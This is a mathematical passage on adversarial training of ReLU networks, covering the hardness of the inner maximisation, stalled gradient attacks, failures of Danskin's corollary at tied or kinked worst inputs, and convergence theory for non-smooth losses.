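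Membership in NP is easy, because running the network on a proposed input checks it. For hardness, the proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a network. Such a formula consists of clauses, each requiring at least one of three literals to be true, where a literal is a Boolean variable or its negation. The network has one input $x_j$ per variable, and a literal has the value $x_j$ or $1 - x_j$. If $s_i(x)$ is the sum of the three literals in clause $i$, one ReLU computes

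$$c_i(x) = 1 - \sigma(1 - s_i(x)).$$

For inputs of 0 and 1, $c_i$ is 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. The formula is satisfiable if and only if all the $c_i$ can equal 1 at once.

Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil the reduction, since setting every $x_j$ to $1/2$ makes each $s_i$ equal to 1.5 and so appears to satisfy every clause. To exclude them, Katz and colleagues add the expression $\sigma(\rho - x_j) + \sigma(x_j - 1 + \rho)$ for a small $\rho > 0$ and require its value to lie between 0 and $\rho$. As printed, this step does not work, because the expression is zero at $x_j = 1/2$. A different pair of units repairs it:

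$$h(x_j) = \sigma(x_j) - \sigma(2x_j - 1).$$

On $[0,1]$ this function rises from 0 to $1/2$ and falls back to 0, so it vanishes only at the two ends.

The repaired construction also shows that the inner maximisation itself is hard. With $K$ clauses and $d$ variables, let

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^K c_i(x) - \sum_{j=1}^d h(x_j).$$

This is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $K + 2d$ units. On the cube $[0,1]^d$ its output never exceeds $K$, and it reaches $K$ only at an assignment of zeros and ones that satisfies every clause. The cube is the maximum-norm ball of radius $1/2$ around $(1/2, \dots, 1/2)$. An algorithm that found the exact maximum over every such ball in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) also use the work of Katz and colleagues to show that maximising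 the loss over a box is NP-hard.

These results concern the worst case over all networks, so a particular trained network may be much easier to search, for example if few of its gates can flip near the training data.

### Approximating the smallest attack

Weng and colleagues prove that one version of the problem is hard even to approximate. They take a ReLU network $F$ with $n$ hidden units and an input $x$ where $F(x) \le 0$, and ask for the smallest $r$ such that some $x'$ with $\|x' - x\|_1 \le r$ has $F(x') > 0$. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this $r$ within a factor of $(1 - o(1))\ln n$. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, there is a fixed $c$ between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm running in time $2^{o(n^c)}$ achieves this factor.

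The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a given family that together contain all $n$ elements. Each of the $d$ sets becomes one input coordinate $u_j$, which passes through

$$t_j = -\sigma(1/d - u_j) + \sigma(u_j - 1 + 1/d).$$

This value is negative when $u_j$ is near 0, zero in the middle, and positive only when $u_j$ exceeds $1 - 1/d$. For each element the network takes the largest $t_j$ among the sets that contain it, and the output is the smallest of these values over all elements. At $u = 0$ the output is $-1/d$. To make it positive, the adversary has to raise the coordinates of a complete cover almost to 1, and in the 1-norm each of them costs nearly one unit. The smallest successful attack therefore has nearly the size of the smallest cover, which is known to be hard to approximate within this factor. (The maxima and minima need further ReLUs,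 since $\max(a,b) = a + \sigma(b-a)$. Counting those as well would change the constant in front of the logarithm.)

The theorem is about the distance to the decision boundary in the 1-norm. It does not rule out a good approximation of the largest loss at a fixed radius, and it does not cover maximum-norm attacks.

Weng and colleagues also give a fast method that bounds the worst case from the safe side. If a unit's argument $z$ ranges over $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, two parallel lines enclose the ReLU:

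$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \ \le\ \sigma(z) \ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

Replacing each undecided unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that follows it, gives a linear function of the input that bounds the output from above. The dual-norm formula gives the maximum of this function. The worst loss lies between the loss an attack finds and the upper bound from this relaxation, but the gap can be wide. For a two-layer MNIST network, Weng and colleagues certified a maximum-norm radius of 0.031, while the attacks they compared needed 0.129 to change the prediction. For a four-layer network, the corresponding radii were 0.008 and 0.130.

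### Two attacks that stall

Gradient attacks such as PGD avoid the enumeration by following the slope, but they can fail even when the network has a single input and one or two units. Suppose the clean input is 0, the allowed interval is $[-1, 1]$, and the label is $-1$, so the attacker wants a large output.

The first network is $\sigma(x) + 2\sigma(-x)$, which outputs $x$ for positive $x$ and $-2x$ for negative $x$. The slope at 0.1 is $+1$, so PGD started there climbs to $x = 1$, where the output is 1. The true maximum is 2, at $x = -1$. The logistic loss under this attack is 1.31, while the worst-case loss is 2.13. PGD ends at $x = 1$ from every positive start. If both ReLU derivatives at zero are taken to be 0, PGD started at exactly zero does not move.

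This failure occurs because the network's output is not a concave function of its input. A concave function lies on or above its chords, which makes every local maximum a global one. Here the outputs at the two ends average 1.5, but the output at the midpoint is 0. The attack has to cross this valley to reach the higher end, but the gradient points the other way.

In the second network, $\sigma(x - 0.5)$, the largest output is 0.5, at $x = 1$. PGD started at $x = 0$ never moves, because the unit is inactive there and ReLU's zero slope makes the gradient zero whatever the weight is. An attacker who looked at the weight would know to increase $x$, since the weight is positive and the output therefore never decreases as $x$ grows.

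Random restarts help with one input, because a quarter of all starts lie above 0.5. With $d$ inputs, the unit $\sigma\big(\sum_j x_j - d + 0.5\big)$ on the cube $[-1,1]^d$ also has the maximum 0.5, but it is active only in a corner occupying a fraction $4^{-d}/d!$ of the cube. For $d = 10$, about one start in four trillion lands there.

Both problems can occur together. In the two-unit network of the table above, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and label $+1$, a third of the square has $x_2 < 0$. If the attack starts there, the second unit is inactive, so the attack only lowers $x_1$ until the first unit becomes inactive too. It stops at margin 0 and misses the worst margin, $-0.4$, which PGD finds when it starts from the clean input.

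The linear relaxation of Weng and colleagues gives the exact maximum in both one-input examples. On $[-1,1]$ it bounds the first network from above by $1.5 - 0.5x$ and the second by $0.25(x+1)$, and the largest values of these bounds are 2 and 0.5. With many inputs the maximum it gives is usually not exact, because different units reach the ends of their ranges at different corners of the cube.

### A penalty on the distance

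Sinha and colleagues change the inner problem so that gradient ascent can solve it. Instead of confining the adversary to a ball, they charge for distance. Write $g(x')$ for the loss at $x'$ with the weights fixed. The adversary then maximises

$$\phi_\lambda = \max_{x'} \big[\, g(x') - \lambda\|x' - x\|_2^2 \,\big]$$

for a penalty weight $\lambda > 0$. If $g$ is $L$-smooth in the input, the quadratic upper bound behind the descent lemma applies to it, and subtracting the penalty changes the coefficient of the quadratic term from $\tfrac{L}{2}$ to $\tfrac{L}{2} - \lambda$. For $\lambda > L/2$ the penalised loss is therefore strongly concave. It has exactly one maximum, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size approaches it at a geometric rate. (Sinha and colleagues use the threshold $\lambda > L$, which covers other distance costs as well.)

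The penalised value $\phi_\lambda$ also bounds the worst-case loss over the Euclidean ball. Within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ the penalty is at most $\lambda\varepsilon^2$, so the worst-case loss is at most $\phi_\lambda + \lambda\varepsilon^2$. Sinha and colleagues prove a more general version for an adversary who may shift the whole data distribution, as long as the average squared distance stays within a limit.

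Strong concavity also helps the outer loop, because it makes the worst input unique. If the gradients of the loss are Lipschitz in both weights and inputs, the worst input moves at most in proportion to the change in the weights, so the average of $\phi_\lambda$ is smooth in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent then reduces the average squared gradient norm at rate $1/\sqrt{T}$, down to a floor proportional to the error of the inner maximisation. This guarantees an approximate stationary point but not a small loss.

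However, the method handles only small perturbations, because it needs a large $\lambda$, which keeps the adversary close to the clean input. When Sinha and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ in an MNIST experiment, the inner problem lost strong concavity for more than 10% of the data. The argument also fails for the squared maximum norm, which does not curve in every direction.

No quadratic penalty is large enough to make the function concave at a kink where the slope increases. For example, the two-unit network $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)$ computes $|x|$, and the penalised function $|x| - \lambda x^2$ has two maxima for every $\lambda > 0$, at $x = \pm 1/(2\lambda)$, with a local minimum at zero. Increasing $\lambda$ brings the maxima closer together but never merges them, because the slope of $|x|$ jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at a single point while the slope of the penalty changes gradually. In the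 first stalled network, the maxima also differ in height, with $1/(4\lambda)$ on the right and $1/\lambda$ on the left, so an ascent from the right reaches only a quarter of the true maximum whatever the penalty. The second stalled network has zero gradient at $x = 0$ for every $\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.25$, the attack stays at 0, while the best input is $x = 2$, with value 0.5.

Rounding off the kink restores the guarantee for large enough $\lambda$. The function $\sqrt{x^2 + s^2}$ approximates $|x|$ and has curvature at most $1/s$, so the guarantee holds when $\lambda > 1/(2s)$. This threshold grows without limit as $s$ shrinks, however, and above it the best input is $x = 0$, so the adversary gains nothing by moving. Sinha and colleagues recommend replacing ReLU with a smooth activation such as the exponential linear unit.

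### What a converged attack certifies

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) analyses the attack without adding a penalty. The attack is projected gradient ascent in a Euclidean ball, applied to a network with one hidden layer, squared loss and the softplus activation $\log(1 + e^z)$, a smooth approximation of ReLU. The weights are random, as at the start of training, and the prediction error stays between two positive constants throughout the ball. The width $m$ is at least of order $d^{5/2}$, and the radius $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $1/(\log m)^2$. Under these conditions, with high probability, an attack with a small enough step size $\eta$ reaches a point within order $\sqrt{\eta}$ of a local maximum after order $1/\eta^2$ steps.

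Inside the ball, the gradient does not vanish, so the loss keeps rising until the attack reaches the surface. On the surface, only the part of the gradient tangent to it matters, and this part is large except near critical points. The proof uses second derivatives to show that none of these critical points is a saddle, and for small $\varepsilon$ the attack's path stays away from the local minima of the loss. Deng and colleagues state that if the radius is below a further threshold, the loss has only one local maximum on the surface, which is then the global one.

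Replacing ReLU with softplus changes the result in both stalled examples. Softplus has a positive slope everywhere, so the attack on the second network moves right from any start. In the first network, the slope of the output becomes $3/(1+e^{-x}) - 2$, which is negative for all $x$ below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An attack from 0.1 now goes left to the true maximum, and on any interval $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ with $\varepsilon < 0.69$ the left end is the only maximum. With ReLU, both ends are local maxima for every $\varepsilon$. Shrinking the ball makes a smooth network nearly linear, but not a ReLU network with a kink at the clean input. The function $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$ approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows, and its threshold $(\ln 2)/\beta$ shrinks to zero.

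The next table gives the share of uniformly random starts in $[-1,1]$ from which an attack with very small steps misses the global maximum.

| Activation | $\sigma(x) + 2\sigma(-x)$ | $\sigma(x - 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 75% |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | 50% | 0% |
| Softplus | 15% | 0% |

Leaky ReLU, for which a PGD guarantee exists under further assumptions, removes the flat region but not the valley.

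The theorem of Deng and colleagues does not cover trained weights. In their MNIST experiments with a convolutional network, attacks started near local minima of the loss escaped easily at first, but much more slowly after many epochs of adversarial training. However, Mądry and colleagues found that the many local maxima of the loss typically have very similar values, so missing the global maximum usually makes little difference. Other proofs show that, for random and lazily trained networks, one gradient step can change the prediction, which is a weaker goal than maximising the loss.

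A different approach is to check the point that an attack returns. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a first-order stationarity condition for this purpose. At the attack's current point $x^k$, it measures how much a linear approximation of the loss could still rise within the perturbation set:

$$c(x^k) = \max_{x' \in B(x)} \langle x' - x^k, \nabla g(x^k)\rangle = \varepsilon\|\nabla g(x^k)\|_1 - \langle x^k - x, \nabla g(x^k)\rangle.$$

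The second form holds for maximum-norm attacks. The value is never negative, and it is zero if the gradient is zero or if the attack has reached the corner the gradient points to.

For a concave loss, $c(x^k)$ bounds the gap between the current loss and its global maximum, because the loss lies below its linear approximation. In general, a value of zero shows only that the attack has no first-order improvement left. The value is zero at both stalled points above, $x = 1$ in the first network and $x = 0$ in the second. If the gates are set to 0 at the kink, it is also zero at $x = 0$ in the first network, where the output is at its minimum, so a value of zero does not guarantee a local maximum.

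Wang and colleagues use the condition in a convergence theorem for training, which assumes that the loss is smooth and, within each perturbation set, strongly concave in the input with some constant $\mu > 0$. Under these assumptions, if $c \le \tau$, the attack is within $\sqrt{\tau/\mu}$ of the unique global maximum. The weight gradient is then nearly correct, and training approaches a stationary point up to an error proportional to $\tau/\mu$. They justify the smoothness assumption by citing earlier results that very wide ReLU networks are "semi-smooth". The strong concavity assumption is a greater obstacle, because a ReLU network trained with a convex loss function cannot satisfy it.

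The condition is still informative in practice. On CIFAR10, Wang and colleagues sorted adversarial examples by their value of $c$ and found that lower values went with higher loss and lower accuracy. They also found that training worked better when they began with weak attacks and gradually required smaller values of $c$ than when they solved the inner problem well from the start. For a small convolutional network, this raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 40.0% to 42.4%.

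*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) connects the condition to the path of the attack. The paper studies TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and its argument uses a toy case with a single input, where the steps add up to more than $\varepsilon$. If the gradient keeps its sign, PGD from the clean input reaches the end of the interval and $c$ is zero. A positive $c$ therefore means that the gradient changed sign along the way, which suggests a rugged loss. An attack whose steps all point the same way can still miss the worst input, as in the first stalled example, where it starts from 0.1 and ends at the lower maximum.

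Gao and colleagues avoid the question by proving convergence for the loss under whatever attack the training uses, without assuming that the attack finds even a local maximum.

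## When the gradient at an adversarial example misleads

The outer step of adversarial training ignores how the worst input changes with the weights, so the outer loop would still need a proof even if the attack always found that input. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which ignoring this change is valid.

### Danskin's theorem and its corollary

Let $J(W,\delta)$ be the loss of one training example at the perturbed input $x+\delta$, let $S$ be the set of allowed perturbations, and let $\Phi(W) = \max_{\delta\in S} J(W,\delta)$. The robust loss is the average of $\Phi$ over the examples. In the version that Mądry and colleagues use, the theorem assumes that $S$ is compact, that $J$ is differentiable in $W$ for every $\delta$, and that the gradient $\nabla_W J$ is continuous in $W$ and $\delta$ together. Then $\Phi$ has a one-sided derivative in every direction $h$, namely

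$$\Phi'(W;h) = \lim_{t\downarrow 0}\frac{\Phi(W+th)-\Phi(W)}{t} = \max_{\delta\in S^*(W)} \langle h, \nabla_W J(W,\delta)\rangle,$$

where $S^*(W)$ is the set of worst perturbations at $W$. If there is only one worst perturbation, $\Phi$ is differentiable at $W$, and its gradient is the gradient of $J$ at that perturbation.

Let $\bar\delta$ be any worst perturbation and let $p = \nabla_W J(W,\bar\delta)$. Mądry and colleagues conclude, as a corollary, that if $p$ is not zero, then $-p$ is a descent direction for $\Phi$. Their proof substitutes $h = p$ into the formula and obtains $\Phi'(W;p) \ge \|p\|^2 > 0$.

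This inequality shows that the worst-case loss rises along $p$. It would also fall along $-p$ if $\Phi$ were differentiable, but a one-sided derivative allows it to rise both ways, as $|\theta|$ does from zero. For the direction the algorithm actually takes, the theorem gives

$$\Phi'(W;-p) = -\min_{\delta\in S^*(W)} \langle p, \nabla_W J(W,\delta)\rangle.$$

The derivative is negative only if the gradient at every worst perturbation has a positive inner product with $p$.

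### Tied worst inputs

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. Cevher (2023), a co-author of the paper, gives a one-line counterexample in his lecture *Mathematics of Data*. Let the loss be $J = \theta\delta$ with $\delta\in[-1,1]$, so that the worst-case loss is $\Phi(\theta) = |\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ is a worst perturbation. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ at $\delta = 1$ is 1, so a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ moves $\theta$ to $-\eta$ and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to $\eta$.

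Since $\theta = 0$ is the minimum of $|\theta|$, no other direction would have done better. The gradient can also fail to give a descent direction when one exists. This can happen with a linear classifier that has weights $w = (1,0)$ and is trained with logistic loss on the single example $x = (1,0)$ with label $+1$, under a maximum-norm attack of radius 0.6. When $w_1$ is positive, the worst margin is $0.4w_1 - 0.6|w_2|$. Because $w_2 = 0$, the adversary can move the second coordinate anywhere in its range without changing the loss. If it picks the input $(0.4, 0.6)$, the gradient step adds a multiple $s$ of this vector to the weights, and the worst margin becomes $0.4 - 0.2s$. The robust loss rises for every positive step size, although increasing $w_1$ alone would lower it.

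With a step size of 1, training continues as follows.

| Weights | Worst input used next | Robust loss | Distance to $(3,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0.4,\ 0.6)$ | 0.513 | 2.00 |
| $(1.161,\ 0.241)$ | $(0.4,\ -0.6)$ | 0.546 | 1.86 |
| $(1.329,\ -0.012)$ | $(0.4,\ 0.6)$ | 0.465 | 1.67 |

The loss goes up on the first step, but the weights still move closer to $(3,0)$, where the robust loss is only 0.263. Convexity guarantees that small enough steps bring the weights closer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a stronger form of Danskin's theorem that holds when the loss is convex in the weights. In this form, the subgradients of $\Phi$ are exactly the convex combinations of the gradients at the worst perturbations. The gradient at any single worst perturbation is therefore a subgradient, so the distance argument for linear models applies to it.

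A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so a gradient step may reduce neither the loss nor the distance to better weights. Subtracting $3\sigma(\theta-1)$ from the loss in Cevher's example gives $\Phi(\theta) = |\theta| - 3\sigma(\theta - 1)$. The subtracted term is zero near $\theta = 0$, so a step from there along the gradient at $\delta = 1$ still leads to $-\eta$, where $\Phi$ is higher. But $\Phi$ is now lower than at zero only when $\theta > 1.5$, so the step moves away from every better weight.

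Danskin's formula also gives the direction of steepest descent, which is opposite to the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients at all the worst perturbations. In the classifier above, these gradients are negative multiples of $(0.4, s)$ for $s$ between $-0.6$ and $0.6$. The shortest has $s = 0$, so the best step increases $w_1$ and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. If the shortest vector is zero, no direction lowers the loss to first order. Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), an algorithm by Latorre and colleagues, follows this principle by computing many maximisers instead of one.

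Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on CIFAR10. In networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales activations using averages over a batch of examples), DDi raised robustness faster in the early stages and was more stable. With ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training still performed better, which they say current theory cannot explain. Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

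A later test on film reviews, reported in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), was also unfavourable to DDi. DDi appeared to raise a language model's accuracy under one text attack from 20% to 67%, but much of this gain came from extreme confidence. The predicted probabilities barely changed as the attack altered the text, so it had little to guide it. When the attacker first rescaled the model's outputs to a sensible level of confidence, accuracy fell to 23%. The test used discrete changes to text, so it has little bearing on DDi for images.

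Exact ties are rare, but near ties can cause similar problems. If the second weight of the classifier starts at 0.01 instead of 0, the worst input is unique and the gradient gives a true descent direction. But even a small step moves $w_2$ past zero, where a different input becomes the worst, and any step size above about 0.15 raises the robust loss. Near ties seem to be common in networks. Mądry and colleagues found local maxima of similar height that lay about as far apart as random points of the perturbation set. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* likewise shows that optimised perturbations of the same image stay well apart.

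### Worst inputs on a kink

Ties between worst perturbations can invalidate the gradient only at exceptional weights. This follows from a short argument that *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) adapts from economics. Let $\delta^*$ be a worst perturbation at $W$. The difference $\Phi(V) - J(V,\delta^*)$ is never negative and is zero at $V = W$, so $V = W$ minimises it. If both terms are differentiable there, their gradients must be equal, however many other worst perturbations there are. For the networks considered here, $\Phi$ is locally Lipschitz and therefore differentiable except on a set of measure zero.

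The argument still requires $J(\cdot,\delta^*)$ to have a gradient at $W$, and with ReLU it may not have one. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have measure zero, so training will never hit them. This is reasonable for ordinary training, where the inputs are fixed and randomly initialised weights almost surely miss the kinks. But an attacker chooses the inputs after seeing the weights, and the best choice may be exactly on a kink.

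A network with one trained weight $w$ and a fixed bias $b$ shows the effect. Let

$$f = -\sigma(wx - b) - 2\sigma(b - wx),$$

and suppose that the attacker maximises $f$ itself. The output is never positive, and it reaches its maximum, 0, only where $wx = b$. With $b = 2$ and inputs between 1 and 3, the worst input is $x = 2/w$ for every $w$ between $2/3$ and 2. It is on the kink of both units throughout this interval, and the worst-case value is constantly 0. The correct derivative with respect to $w$ is therefore 0.

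An attack with finite precision returns an $x$ that is slightly too large or too small. If $x$ is too large, the first unit is active and the weight gradient is $-x$. If $x$ is too small, the second unit is active and the gradient is $2x$. At $w = 1$ these gradients are about $-2$ and $4$, and they do not approach the correct value as the error in $x$ shrinks.

PGD shows the same behaviour. Starting at 1.505 with steps of 0.1, it reaches 2.005 after five steps and then alternates between 1.905 and 2.005. Whether the number of steps is even or odd then determines whether the weight gradient is $3.81$ or $-2.005$, and so whether training decreases or increases $w$. Either way, a short training step leaves the worst-case value unchanged.

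The optimum of a maximum-norm attack often lies on a kink, where the argument of at least one ReLU unit is zero. This is because the output is linear in the input inside each activation region, and a linear function on a polytope has its maximum at a corner. Unless that corner is also a corner of the cube of allowed inputs, it lies on a kink. The attack tends towards kinks where the slope of its objective drops, as at the top of a roof, and away from those where the slope increases, which form valleys.

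The two-unit network used earlier, $\sigma(x_1) - \sigma(x_2)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, comes close to this case. Its worst margin, $-0.4$, occurs at every input with $x_2 = 0.4$ and $x_1$ between $-0.1$ and 0. Changing the second unit's weights from $(0,1)$ to $(t,1)$, with any $t$ between 0 and 1, makes $(0, 0.4)$ the only worst input, and the first unit is exactly at its kink there. The margin's gradient in the first unit's weights is about $(0, 0.4)$ just to the right of this input and zero just to the left. The gradient of the worst margin in the same weights is $(0, 0.4t)$, as if the gate had the fractional value $t$.

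The fraction comes from the attacker's side of the problem. At the kink, the margin's slope in $x_1$ is $1 - t$ on the right and $-t$ on the left. Averaging these slopes in proportions $t$ and $1 - t$ gives zero, so the attacker has no reason to move. Averaging the two weight gradients in the same proportions gives the correct gradient. In the one-weight example, the proportions are $2/3$ and $1/3$, which combine $-x$ and $2x$ into 0. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, returns the gradient on one side of the kink instead of this average.

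### Attacks that stop early

The theorem also assumes that the attack finds an exact maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply otherwise, but that adversarial training still works well empirically. In practice, attacks usually stop after a fixed number of steps, and Mądry and colleagues used seven when training on CIFAR10. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) examined attacks from AutoAttack, a widely used package for testing robustness, on 88 CIFAR10 images and 85 larger photographs. The default step limits, though much higher than seven, mostly stopped the attacks too soon, and the number of steps needed varied from image to image.

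If the loss is convex in the weights, an approximate maximum is nearly as good as an exact one. Suppose that the loss at the perturbation $\delta$ is within $\tau$ of the maximum, and let $g = \nabla_W J(W,\delta)$. The subgradient inequality from the linear case then holds with an error of $\tau$,

$$\Phi(V) \ \ge\ \Phi(W) - \tau + \langle g, V - W\rangle \quad\text{for every } V,$$

and the convergence bound becomes worse by at most $\tau$.

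The gradient may still be far from correct. In the example $J = \theta\delta$ at $\theta = 0.001$, the perturbation $\delta = -1$ has a loss only 0.002 below the maximum, but its gradient is $-1$ instead of $1$. A proof that the gradient is nearly correct requires the perturbation to be close to a worst one and the gradient to vary continuously with the perturbation. Wang and colleagues assume strong concavity and smoothness, which would provide both, but ReLU networks lack these properties.

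Without convexity, an attack that stops at a local maximum can make training increase the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to a smaller set $S'$ in which the local maximum is the global one. If it is the only maximum in $S'$ and the loss is differentiable, a small enough step does lower the worst loss over $S'$. The loss elsewhere in $S$ may rise, however. Consider the network

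$$(1+\theta)\,\sigma(x) + (2-\theta)\,\sigma(-x)$$

on the interval $[-1,1]$, with an attacker that wants a large output. At $\theta = 0$ this is the first network on which PGD stalled earlier, stopping at $x = 1$ from any positive start. The output's derivative with respect to $\theta$ is 1 there, so a training step of 0.1 lowers $\theta$ to $-0.1$. The output at $x = 1$ falls from 1 to 0.9, but the worst output, at $x = -1$, rises from 2 to 2.1. As long as the attack keeps starting on the positive side, this continues until $\theta = -1$, where the worst output is 3. Random starts on both sides would produce opposite steps that cancel on average, although the best value is $\theta = 1/2$.

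### A gradient for functions with kinks

Non-smooth optimisation replaces the gradient with a set. Let $F$ be a locally Lipschitz function, so that it has a gradient almost everywhere. Its Clarke subdifferential at $W$ is the convex hull of all limits of gradients at nearby points:

$$\partial F(W) = \mathrm{conv}\big\{\lim_k \nabla F(W_k) : W_k \to W,\ F \text{ differentiable at } W_k\big\}.$$

If $F$ is continuously differentiable near $W$, the set contains only the gradient. If $F$ is convex, the set contains exactly the ordinary subgradients. For ReLU at zero, it is the interval $[0,1]$. A point is stationary if $\partial F(W)$ contains zero. This is necessary for a local minimum but not sufficient, since both $|\theta|$ and $-|\theta|$ have the subdifferential $[-1,1]$ at zero.

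Danskin's theorem has a version for this set. If $J$ is continuous and is Lipschitz in the weights with a constant that works for all perturbations, then

$$\partial\Phi(W) \subseteq \mathrm{conv}\big\{\lim_k \nabla_W J(W_k,\delta_k) : W_k\to W,\ \delta_k\to\delta\in S^*(W)\big\},$$

where the limits use only points at which the gradients exist. When the assumptions of the original theorem hold, the two sets are equal, so the gradient at any worst perturbation belongs to $\partial\Phi(W)$. It may still not give a descent direction, as the linear classifier showed.

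With ReLU, the right-hand set can be much larger. In the one-weight example, it is the interval from $-x$ to $2x$, although $\partial\Phi(w)$ contains only zero. So the inclusion guarantees that the correct derivative is an average of gradients at nearby inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that any one of these gradients is correct.

Automatic differentiation, the software technique behind backpropagation, can also introduce an error. It applies the chain and sum rules to each elementary operation and uses a fixed number, usually 0, as the derivative of ReLU at its kink. For example, $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x)$ equals $x$, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but at $x = 0$ the software computes $0 + 0 = 0$, which is not in the Clarke subdifferential $\{1\}$. If the fixed number is $c$, the result is $2c$, which is correct only when $c = 1/2$. Other formulas would need other values. The sum rule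 fails because the subdifferential of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the subdifferentials.

### Convergence to stationary points

Research on non-smooth optimisation resolves many of these difficulties for ordinary training. In *Stochastic Subgradient Method Converges on Tame Functions* (2020), Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues study the update $W_{k+1} = W_k - \eta_k(v_k + \xi_k)$, where $v_k$ is any element of $\partial F(W_k)$ and $\xi_k$ is random noise with mean zero and bounded variance. The step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. If the weights stay bounded and $F$ is tame, every limit point of the weights is stationary with probability one, and the loss converges. Tameness excludes functions with infinitely many oscillations in a bounded region. Standard losses of ReLU networks are tame, and so are their maxima over a ball.

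The proof uses a chain rule. Along any smooth path $W(t)$, at almost every moment,

$$\frac{d}{dt}F(W(t)) = \langle v, W'(t)\rangle \quad\text{for every } v\in\partial F(W(t)).$$

For small step sizes, the algorithm approximately follows a continuous path with velocity $-v$. This path either crosses a kink in an instant, which does not affect the total change in loss, or moves along it, where every element of the subdifferential gives the same rate of change. The loss therefore falls at rate $\|v\|^2$ until the path reaches a stationary point.

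Bolte and Pauwels extend the argument to automatic differentiation in *Conservative Set Valued Fields, Automatic Differentiation, Stochastic Gradient Methods and Deep Learning* (2021). They define a conservative field as a set-valued substitute for the gradient that satisfies this chain rule, and prove that the outputs of automatic differentiation belong to such a field. Training then converges to points where the field contains zero, which can include false stationary points such as $x = 0$ for the function $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x)$. In a second paper, they show that the usual training methods avoid these false points with probability one.

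For adversarial training with a smooth, tame activation and exact worst inputs, the theorem of Davis and colleagues applies because the computed gradient belongs to the subdifferential of the robust loss. With ReLU, the computed gradient can fall outside that subdifferential. In the one-weight example, let $w$ increase steadily from 1 to 1.5. The worst-case value stays at 0, but the gradients next to the worst input give a rate of change of $-x$ or $2x$ throughout. These gradients do not form a conservative field for the robust loss, because such a field must agree with the robust loss's gradient almost everywhere, and here they disagree on a whole interval.

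Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees little. It gives no bound on the number of steps, and it assumes bounded weights, whereas the logistic loss drives the weights to infinity if the network can classify all perturbed examples correctly. The limit may also be a poor solution, as in the three-point example of Nguyen and colleagues when both units are inactive. In the one-weight example, every $w$ between $2/3$ and 2 is stationary and maximises the worst-case value.

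## The kink in ReLU and the loss of smoothness

The convergence theorem of Davis and colleagues allows kinks but gives no rate. Proofs that do give a rate usually assume a smooth loss, but the inner maximisation and ReLU each rule this out. Weak convexity, a weaker condition, can replace smoothness if the activation is smooth, but it fails for ReLU.

### Kinks from the inner maximisation

A small change to an earlier example shows that a smooth activation does not prevent kinks. Take the network

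$$(1+\theta)\,s(x) + (2-\theta)\,s(-x), \qquad s(z) = \log(1+e^z),$$

with softplus in place of ReLU, inputs in $[-1,1]$, and an attacker that wants a large output. For $\theta$ between $-1$ and 2 the output is convex in $x$, so its maximum lies at an end of the interval. The output is $2.94 - \theta$ at $x=-1$ and $1.94+\theta$ at $x=1$, so the worst output is $2.44 + |\theta - \tfrac12|$. With ReLU it is $1.5 + |\theta-\tfrac12|$. In both networks the worst input jumps from $-1$ to $1$ as $\theta$ passes $1/2$, and the kink there has the same size.

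Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved the bound quoted earlier in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. If the ordinary loss is smooth, the gradients of the robust loss at $W$ and $V$ differ by at most $L\|W-V\| + 2L_x\varepsilon$. The robust loss has the same Lipschitz constant as the ordinary loss. The proof first changes the weights from $W$ to $V$ while keeping the worst input for $W$, which changes the gradient by at most $L\|W-V\|$. It then moves to the worst input for $V$, at most $2\varepsilon$ away, which changes the gradient by at most $2L_x\varepsilon$. In the softplus example the derivative in $\theta$ is $s(x)-s(-x) = x$, so $L = 0$ and $L_x = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the slope of the robust loss jumps from $-1$ to $1$, a change equal to the bound of 2.

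From this bound, Liu and colleagues derive a theorem about stochastic gradient descent with unbiased gradients of bounded variance and step size $1/(L\sqrt{T})$. For large enough $T$ and every $\gamma \ge 2$,

$$P\big(\|\nabla L_*(W_t)\| > \gamma\varepsilon L_x\big) < \frac{4}{\gamma^2 - 2\gamma + 4}.$$

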